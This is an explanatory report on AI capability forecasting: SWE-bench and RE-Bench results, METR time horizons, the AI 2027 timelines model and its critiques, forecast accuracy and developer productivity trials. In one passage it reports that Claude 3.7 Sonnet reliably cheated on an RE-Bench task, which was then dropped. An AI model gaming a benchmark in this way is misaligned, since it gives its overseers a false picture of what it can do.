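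A score can also trigger precautions. In 2024 OpenAI used autonomy tests, including SWE-bench, to help track whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level, but the announcement of SWE-bench Verified gives no score for that level. When a score triggers precautions, underestimating a model's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the company could miss a risky model. GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold, and OpenAI took such differences as a reason to keep testing models during and after training.

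To use a benchmark in a forecasting model, forecasters first estimate when AI will reach a particular result on it, then how much longer AI will need to do the real work that the benchmark leaves out. The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* is a well-documented example.

### The superhuman coder

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence within a year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the first step, the arrival of a superhuman coder, will happen. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would have 3,000 agents, each taking 16 minutes to finish a task that takes the best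 engineer eight hours. The agents must be able to write the code for any researcher's experiment, but they don't have to choose the experiments.

The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends METR's time horizons. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and doubles it every 4.5 months at first. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months after weighing METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, its recent one of 3.5 months and one of 2.5 months from SWE-bench Verified, so that benchmark affects the forecast date. The SWE-bench Verified figure is probably too short, since the time estimates for the benchmark's easiest tasks seem too low.

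### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

Lifland gives more weight to the other method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the saturation of RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, such as writing scripts to train models and speeding up code. Each task has a continuous score, so an AI can do better than the people METR tested. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best AI result at the time, about 0.6, with several attempts per task.

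Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because a model could succeed by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would get in eight hours. They expected agents at that level to do some hours-long jobs alone but to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks.

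A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters then set their own ranges, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

The method then adds one difficulty at a time until the agent can do a company's real coding work. The table gives each forecaster's median estimate in months, at the pace of AI progress in 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a separate set of estimates.

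| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long projects 80% of the time, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work across files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
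| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies do | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The feedback gap accounts for the largest part of the difference between Lifland's and FutureSearch's forecasts. Lifland reasoned that an agent capable of huge projects would already have learned to cope with vague goals. But he noted that progress on easily graded benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he expected. His 80% range for this gap runs from less than a month to almost four years. The FutureSearch forecasters pointed out that AI agents checked their RE-Bench scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that improves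 by making small changes and checking the score would lose much of its advantage without a score.

Later evidence suggests that this gap remained in 2026. In SWE-CoWork, where agents had to get the requirements from simulated colleagues, the best model completed 8 of 101 assignments. But a result like this can't show how many more months of progress are needed to close the gap.

### From months of progress to a date

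The model assumes that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI speeds up only the algorithms. Lifland expected that when RE-Bench was saturated, algorithmic progress would be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024, and that once superhuman coders existed, it would be 8.5 times as fast. Averaging this with the unchanged contribution from computing power puts total progress at about 1.1 times the 2024 pace at the first milestone and 4.75 times at the second.

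If the pace rises smoothly between those points, Lifland's 42.5 months of progress would take about 21 months. Counted from late 2026, near the middle of his range for saturation, that puts a superhuman coder in the second half of 2028. The full simulation, which draws every input at random from its range, gave a median of December 2028. The date for automated coding therefore already depends on the claim that AI coding accelerates research.

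The same method gave medians of 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland's overall median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. In every model, 2027 was among the most likely single years for a superhuman coder to arrive, which is a much weaker claim than expecting one by then.

### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines. The forecasters later replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

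One objection is to how the model extends time horizons. Lifland gave a 45% chance that horizons would grow faster than exponentially, in which case each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months. The table compares this with a constant doubling time, before counting any help from AI. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed widely about the 80% horizon a superhuman coder needs, and the last row shows a far longer one for comparison.

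| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 22.9 | 103 months | 41 months |

With the faster curve, the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, so the wait cannot exceed 45 months, however long the required horizon. Lifland requires a horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but this adds only eight months. The choice of curve therefore matters more than the forecasters' beliefs about how hard the job is.

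The forecasters defended the faster curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. They argue that an AI better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon must eventually grow without limit. They also expect very long tasks to depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 would require less new ability than going from one minute to two. These are reasonable arguments that growth will speed up at some point, but they don't show that the speed-up had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right rate. Lifland had already changed the model in May 2025 to make the rate uncertain and let the speed-up begin later.

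titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past badly. The forecasters traced this largely to a bug in how they had calculated AI's contribution to research. Fixing it delayed the time-horizon method's median by nine months. All the corrections together, including some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median on that method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

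Both sides agree that many different curves fit the past data. titotal concludes that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model, while the forecasters think a flawed model is better than intuition alone. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, whose benefits take years to arrive. Ignoring AI forecasts in that decision amounts to assuming that AI won't change legal careers soon.

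### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) changed the milestone from a superhuman coder to an automated coder, a system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. This is less demanding because the agents don't have to be 30 times as fast. The new model drops RE-Bench and the list of gaps. It extends METR's time horizons directly, then allows for slower growth in computing power and for AI's contribution to research.

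The new model's median date for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old model's, mainly because it assumes that AI helps research less before coding is fully automated. The forecasters say that this correction changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

The new model has the same weakness that titotal had criticised. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one of the new model's 33 parameters, which controls whether longer horizons become easier to double, can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note offers an eight-parameter alternative.

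By April 2026 the dates had moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of METR's new measurements, both assumed that the time horizon doubles faster than every 5.5 months, their previous figure. Kokotajlo now used four months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He based this change on judgement rather than measurement, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, it brings the date forward by about six months.

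In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other ways to estimate when one will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2 and the uplift from an automated coder at 20, and assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. That quantity would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

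This method is less sensitive to its inputs than the time-horizon one. The date would be about May 2029 if the current uplift were only 1.2, and September 2027 if it were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. But the estimates of current uplift rely heavily on engineers' reports of their own speed. The similarity of the three methods' dates, which encouraged Kokotajlo, is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices.

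The forecasters also check the AI 2027 scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

A larger change came in November, in response to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected such a system sooner than the others in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the update, puts the chance of it arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. By November the forecasters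 were relying less on AI's performance on coding tests and more on the pace of research at Anthropic.

### Greenblatt's evidence from very large tasks

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has changed his forecast in both directions. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be capable of fully automating AI R&D by the start of 2029. That August he lowered it to about 15%, because the year's progress had been steady rather than dramatic. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains his reasoning in three steps:

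- He gave only a 25% chance that AI would succeed at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028.
- From there, he expected the automation of research engineering to take about two more years, even with AI's help.
- He expected full automation of AI R&D to take another three to 18 months, because research involves more than engineering.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability of just under 30%, raised in early 2026, that AI will reach the point where a company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. It gives perhaps 26% for full automation, a slightly stronger milestone at which losing the human researchers would slow research by only about 5%.

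The new evidence included two software projects that Greenblatt thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders to keep going, his agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code quality was low. He estimated that the 50% time horizon was between a month and several years on tasks like these, which are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is roughly 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected about four times. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter.

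Agents do well on such projects because they can write tests and then keep changing the program until it passes them. A bad decision delays the project but seldom ruins it, because a later test exposes the mistake. In the ten-step project, by contrast, one undetected failure ruins the whole project.

Greenblatt also tried a hard AI research task whose results were easy to check. The agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding ideas or deciding which to pursue. He acknowledges that most AI research is harder to check and requires new ideas. His update therefore comes less from seeing AI do research than from seeing coding ability grow faster than he had expected. He doesn't name the projects, so other people can't inspect the results.

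### From automated coding to transformative AI

The AI Futures Model sets out the route from automated coding to superintelligence. The full argument has five steps:

1. AI writes the code for a company's experiments.
2. The company gets more research done, so its algorithms improve faster.
3. The improved AI becomes better at choosing and interpreting experiments, until it can replace the researchers.
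4. The automated researchers build better AI, which does still better research.
5. The resulting systems outperform experts at almost all mental work, including the design of robots and factories, and transform the economy.

The fourth step may or may not lead to runaway progress. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but the remaining ideas become harder to find. If the AI's research ability improves fast enough to make up for this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Otherwise, progress slows until the company gets more computing power. The AI Futures Model's simulations include both outcomes.

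Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a probability of at least 60% that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, in an essay that daily.dev's *Import AI 455* summarises. His evidence includes near-saturation of SWE-bench and time horizons of about 12 hours, and he argues that most AI progress comes from unglamorous engineering. SWE-bench is weak evidence for his forecast, because a very high score shows only that AI can make small, well-described repairs. The tasks used to measure time horizons are closer to the engineering he has in mind.

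Automating AI research would still leave other work to automate. Greenblatt's median for when AI matters more than people in AI R&D is early 2031, but the median for a wider set of activities that includes mining, manufacturing and military work is late 2034. Cotra's medians for similar milestones are early 2030 and mid-2032.

### Would faster coding mean faster research?

If coding takes up a share c of the time in a research project and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/(1 − c + c/s) times as fast. If coding takes half the time and becomes 30 times as fast, the project becomes only 1.9 times as fast, because everything else takes as long as before. If coding takes 80% of the time, the project becomes 4.4 times as fast. Coding would have to take about 91% of the time to reach Lifland's figure of 8.5.

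Lifland's figure is less extreme than this suggests, because he and Jurkovic expected the first superhuman coder to have research judgement at least as good as the median researcher's, although their definition doesn't require it. A large number of cheap agents could also try ideas that a company wouldn't otherwise have time for. But a speed-up of that size then depends on more than coding, so coding benchmarks alone aren't enough evidence for it.

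Computing power is another limit. An engineer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for chips to run the experiment. When Lifland and Jurkovic considered agents that could saturate RE-Bench, they thought a 50% rise in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%. They assumed that algorithms provide half of all progress, so total progress would be 7.5% faster. In the AI Futures Model, further improvements in coding matter less and less as experiments use up the available computing power.

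Companies could get around part of this limit. AI can make experiments run more efficiently, and a company with plenty of automated labour could favour research that needs few chips. Greenblatt thinks much current progress comes from fairly ordinary ideas, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could still speed up research a lot. He doubts that AI will soon use expensive experiments as well as the best researchers do, because that takes research judgement, which he thought was improving substantially more slowly than other abilities. At that pace, he expected AI to need at least several more years to match those researchers.

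The evidence on research judgement since then is mixed. In the August update, Brendan Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' judgement on research tasks with checkable answers. But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The findings may differ because the design task has no checkable answers.

METR's study of Anthropic could have tested these objections directly. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. But Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how well METR ruled out a shortage of chips or good ideas.

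### How far are the benchmarks from the job?

Forecasters also disagree about how much to discount benchmark results before applying them to research at AI companies. Naam estimated a 33-fold overstatement for OpenAI and attributes it to automatic grading, which favours clear-cut tasks. Greenblatt agrees that time horizons are shorter on companies' internal tasks than on METR's, but in early 2026 he estimated that they differed by a factor of only two or three and saw no sign that the gap was growing quickly.

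The two estimates may be closer than they look, because Naam's gap shrinks to roughly two- to sevenfold if both horizons are measured in the working time of people new to the code. If Greenblatt's factor of three is right and stays constant, and horizons double every four months, an automated coder arrives about six months later. Naam thinks the gap is growing. If so, the horizon on real research work is doubling more slowly than METR's, and the delay is longer for more distant milestones.

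## How accurate were forecasts of the scores, and how far should a result move a timeline?

Most published forecasts of the best SWE-bench Verified score in 2025 were between 6 and 13 points too high. The shortfall was weak evidence that transformative AI is further away, because forecasters with short timelines and those with long ones predicted that year's results about equally well, and faulty tests may have held the scores down.

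### Forecasts and outcomes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known forecast, predicting that coding agents would score 85% by mid-2025. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical method to forecast a score of 87% for the leading agents by January 2026. AI Digest asked readers of its AI newsletter to predict the best score at the end of 2025, and their median answer was 88%.

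In February 2025, a much smaller group of ten people on Metaculus answered *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), a question from a Harvard student group on AI safety. Their median forecast for the end of the year was 94.2%. Five people who answered the same question elsewhere on Metaculus had a median of 79.8%, which was almost exactly right, though five people are too few to be strong evidence of skill.

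Other questions asked for a date. Eleven people answered Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), and 13 answered its *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024).

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |
| AI Digest survey | 88% at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |
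| Metaculus, Harvard group | 94.2% at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 13.3 points too high |
| Metaculus, five forecasters | 79.8% at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 1.1 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues | 87% by January 2026 | 80.9% | 6.1 points too high |
| Metaculus | 75% on 2 August 2025 | 12 June 2025 | 7 weeks too late |
| Metaculus | 90% on 21 September 2025 | April 2026 | over 6 months too early |
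| Pimpale and colleagues | 90% around March 2026 | April 2026 | about a month too early |

The April 2026 date is when Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The official resolution of the 90% question is less clear because it depends on which results Metaculus accepts. In May 2025, Anthropic reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, using several parallel attempts per task, but the 75% question didn't resolve until June, so Metaculus evidently hadn't counted that score.

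The errors in the table are partly due to uneven progress. Scores reached 75% sooner than the Metaculus forecasters expected, rose only about six more points by February 2026, and then jumped by 13 points. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of the January score was therefore off by six points, but their predicted date for reaching 90% was off by only a month.

Forecasters had done well on the original benchmark in 2024. The community estimate for the Metaculus question *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) was 30.9%, and the result was 29.38%. But the question stayed open until 31 December, so people could revise their answers after seeing most of the year's results.

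### Predicting a score from a release date

Pimpale and colleagues first predicted how capable the leading models would be overall, then converted that prediction into a benchmark score. They measured overall capability by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer. A model gains points when users prefer its answer, and more points if the other model is highly rated.

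In the first step, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of the leading models by release date. In the second, they fitted an S-shaped curve that turns a rating into a score:

rating = a × date + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c × rating + d)))

The data determine a, b, c and d. The curve flattens near the top, so equal gains in rating add fewer and fewer points. If one gain raises the score from 50% to 73%, a second equal gain would raise it to 88%, and a third to 95%.

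To choose a forecasting method, the researchers tested six methods on 38 older models and six other benchmarks. They fitted each method to the models released earlier and predicted the scores of those released later. For leading models, the typical error was 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from release dates and 9.5 points when they used Elo ratings as an intermediate step. A measure based on the first principal component of benchmark scores did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but the researchers used Elo because almost every leading model had a rating. Their six-point error on SWE-bench Verified was therefore well within the method's usual range.

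Their second forecast was less accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their own simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, so they projected the two separately. They predicted that simple scaffolds would reach 54% by January 2026, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, about 23 points higher, on the official list that uses a minimal scaffold. The scaffolds differ, so the comparison is rough, but the researchers clearly underestimated how well models would do without elaborate help. They had warned that their method might be too cautious because it ignored the new practice of having models reason longer before answering.

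The 87% forecast assumed that a perfect model could score 100%. If broken tasks had limited the score to between 90% and 95%, scaling the forecast in proportion would give 78% to 83%, close to the actual result. Refitting the curve with the lower limit would probably give a slightly higher forecast than scaling does.

### What was the score when AI 2027 came out?

How badly the AI 2027 forecast missed depends on the starting score used to measure progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo used 72% when they graded it, which matches the 71.7% reported for OpenAI's o3 model. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) used about 65%, the best result on the public leaderboard. A commenter on that post pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 70.3% with parallel attempts and a program that chose the best patch.

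The table compares the gain each starting score implies with the gain that followed. In the last row, the later score also comes from parallel attempts.

| Starting score | Gain needed to reach 85% | Later score | Actual gain | Share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | 13 points | 74.5% | 2.5 points | 19% |
| 65% (wingspan) | 20 points | 75% | 10 points | 50% |
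| 70.3% (parallel attempts) | 14.7 points | 80.2% | 9.9 points | 67% |

Progress was between a fifth and two-thirds as fast as predicted, depending on which scores are compared. The last two rows are a fairer comparison than the first if the 72% came from a more generous set-up than the later 74.5%. A forecast like this needs to state the starting score and how the final one will be measured.

"Mid-2025" was also ambiguous. In a reply to wingspan, Lifland said he had meant the end of August. By then OpenAI had reported 74.9% for GPT-5, so the extra time made almost no difference.

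The prediction had some basis. The scores of Anthropic's Sonnet models had risen from 33.4% in June 2024 to 72.7% in May 2025, about 3.5 points a month. The commenter showed that a straight line through those results reached 83% or 84% by the end of August, but scores stopped following that line.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) defends *AI 2027*, arguing that progress was only about a month behind the scenario and that every August prediction had essentially come true by the end of September. But this score was still short of the predicted 85%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaching 77.2% in September. Scores seem to have passed 85% only in April 2026, about 12 months after the scenario came out instead of the predicted five.

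### Turning predictions into a pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in early 2026 that progress was running at about 0.65 times the scenario's pace, but this figure depends on how they averaged the 15 predictions. Seven concerned computing power. To keep these from dominating, they preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave results between 0.58 and 0.66. Averaging all 15 directly gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

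The individual results were mixed:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the fictional leading company's.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the team's 2025 model. Compared with the curve they had originally published, which contained an error, the pace was only 0.66.
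- AI's contribution to research was behind schedule, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got new dates by stretching the rest of the scenario's timeline. The scenario's advance from automated coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. With their later estimate of about 0.75, the division alone would give mid-2027 to the end of 2028.

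This method assumes that later progress will be delayed in the same proportion as progress in the first few months. wingspan made a similar calculation and got 2029 for self-improving AI, but called it highly speculative. Lifland agreed that a few early benchmark results were a reason to lengthen timelines slightly, but objected to treating them as a major reason to think the scenario's dates were unlikely.

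The second half of the scenario also depends on AI speeding up AI research, which a GitHub-issue score doesn't measure. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress there by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. AI was therefore ahead of the scenario on the measure most relevant to its later predictions, even though it was behind on the average of the early ones.

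### What the survey got right and wrong

The AI Digest survey gives a broader record because it covered several kinds of progress. Epoch AI analysed its 421 responses. Most respondents worked or studied in AI, usually with five years' experience or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. The first column of figures below includes the o3 results, which came out while the survey was open.

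| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
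| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks where the median forecast was too high. The forecasts for two others were almost exactly right, and progress on Cybench was much faster than expected. Whether 2025 seemed like a slow or a fast year for AI would therefore have depended on whether someone followed only SWE-bench Verified or only Cybench.

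Respondents expected a high coding score because they thought reasoning models suited the tasks and companies were working hard to raise their scores. Some also argued that progress is usually fast in the middle of a benchmark's range. Epoch AI considers all these arguments broadly correct and finds it slightly puzzling that the score fell short of the forecasts. Some respondents had even reasoned from the older best score of 55%, which should have lowered their forecasts.

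The median revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, the largest error among the economic forecasts. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024; a better figure for the end of that year was $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue only to double or triple, when it actually grew about 4.8-fold. Even starting from $6.4 billion, tripling would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

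High-ranking forecasters made these mistakes too. Cotra, who came third overall, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Jonas Vollmer, who works at AI Futures Project, came tenth, but SWE-bench Verified was his worst question compared with other forecasters because he had expected faster progress, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

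Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the small advantage of those with longer timelines wasn't statistically significant. Even those with longer timelines mostly expected human-level AI by 2040, so the survey doesn't show how accurate people who expect it in 2070 would have been.

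### How much should one score change a forecast?

Equal accuracy matters because a result can favour one view over another only if the two views gave it different probabilities. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let S be the claim that timelines are short, L the claim that they are long, and R a benchmark result. The probability of short timelines after seeing the result is:

P(S given R) = P(R given S) × P(S) / [P(R given S) × P(S) + P(R given L) × P(L)]

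As a hypothetical example, suppose someone starts with a 20% probability of short timelines, and a new model then gets a high score. If that score had a 90% chance under short timelines and a 70% chance under long ones, the probability of short timelines rises only to about 24% (0.18/(0.18 + 0.56)). If the chances were 50% and 10%, it rises to about 56% (0.10/(0.10 + 0.08)).

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two chances, which is about 1.3 in the first case and 5 in the second, though the score could be identical in both. A score that almost everyone expected is weak evidence, even if it sounds impressive.

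A high score can also be likely under long timelines, because some people who hold them already expect benchmarks to improve quickly. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AI will take several more decades. The two disagree less about future scores than about what the scores mean for the economy. Someone with Erdil's view would not be surprised by a score of 95% and would have little reason to change their timeline.

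### Was the 2025 shortfall evidence for longer timelines?

Missing an expected score can be stronger evidence than reaching it. In the first example, the chance of a miss is 10% under short timelines and 30% under long ones. A miss would lower the probability of short timelines from 20% to about 8%, while a success would raise it only to 24%. On those numbers, someone who had confidently expected a score of 85% or 88% in 2025 should have changed their mind quite a lot.

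But faulty tests could have caused a miss whether timelines are short or long. OpenAI's audit implied that a system that failed every defective task could score at most 83.6%, which is below the forecasts of 85%, 87% and 88%. Suppose there was a 50% chance that faulty tests would keep every 2025 model below the predicted score. The chance of a miss would then be 55% under short timelines and 65% under long ones, and a miss would lower the probability of short timelines only from 20% to about 17%.

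The likelihood of such a limit is debatable. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks held scores near 80%, because it estimates an error rate of only 5% to 10%. It also found that the models it had run had together solved 87% of the tasks, counting each task that at least one model solved. But a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of those models combined to reach the survey's median of 88%. The 87% may be too low, since Epoch AI's scaffold upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly.

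Later scores reached 94% and above, so 83.6% was not a strict limit, though the models of late 2025 may have been worse at passing defective tasks. The shortfall was therefore a small reason to expect slower progress, and an even smaller one once scores passed 90% a few months later.

The jump to 93.9% needs a similar discount in the other direction, because memorised solutions can produce a high score whether timelines are short or long. If a model in the second example had a 30% chance of reaching that score from memory alone, the probability of a high score would rise to 65% under short timelines and 37% under long ones. The result would then raise the probability of short timelines from 20% to about 31%, instead of 56%.

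### How forecasters changed their timelines

Few forecasters publish the probabilities needed for this calculation, but we can work backwards from their conclusions. When Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, his odds rose from about 0.18 to 0.41. He therefore treated the new evidence as roughly 2.3 times as likely if automation was coming by then as if it was not. If timelines are long, his agents' work on very large software projects is harder to explain than another rise on a familiar benchmark.

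The AI 2027 team lengthened its timelines during 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. The AI Futures Project did not list a SWE-bench Verified score among its reasons for the April change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter, though better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. They made a larger change in November because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. That estimate was imprecise, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

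Zvi thinks the November updates were in the right direction but worries that some people overreacted. He also argues that many of them should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace and METR's report was predictable. That is a fair criticism of anyone who had believed the companies, but an outside estimate was new evidence for people who had doubted them, even though METR's wide range was also consistent with a much smaller acceleration.

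## What happened to software output and AI research as scores rose?

Developers who use AI agents write far more code than before but release only somewhat more software, and total use of new apps hasn't risen. In AI research, agents can do all the engineering for a project, but in one demanding outside test they didn't produce research that experts would accept. AI companies report large gains in their own productivity, but outsiders can only partly check these claims.

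### The trial that found a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that measured how long experienced programmers took with and without AI. The trial recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked for five years on a project with 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

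The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five: the developers' overoptimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of access to the developers' unwritten knowledge.

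Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already resolve over 60% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so a model could score that well and still slow an expert down. Maintainers work much faster on their own code than newcomers do, so an agent that is faster than a newcomer might still not help a maintainer.

Becker and colleagues randomly chose when developers could use AI, so the trial is good evidence that AI caused the slowdown. But it covers only 16 developers, all working on mature projects with tools from early 2025. The researchers say their results are consistent with large speed-ups in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

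### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

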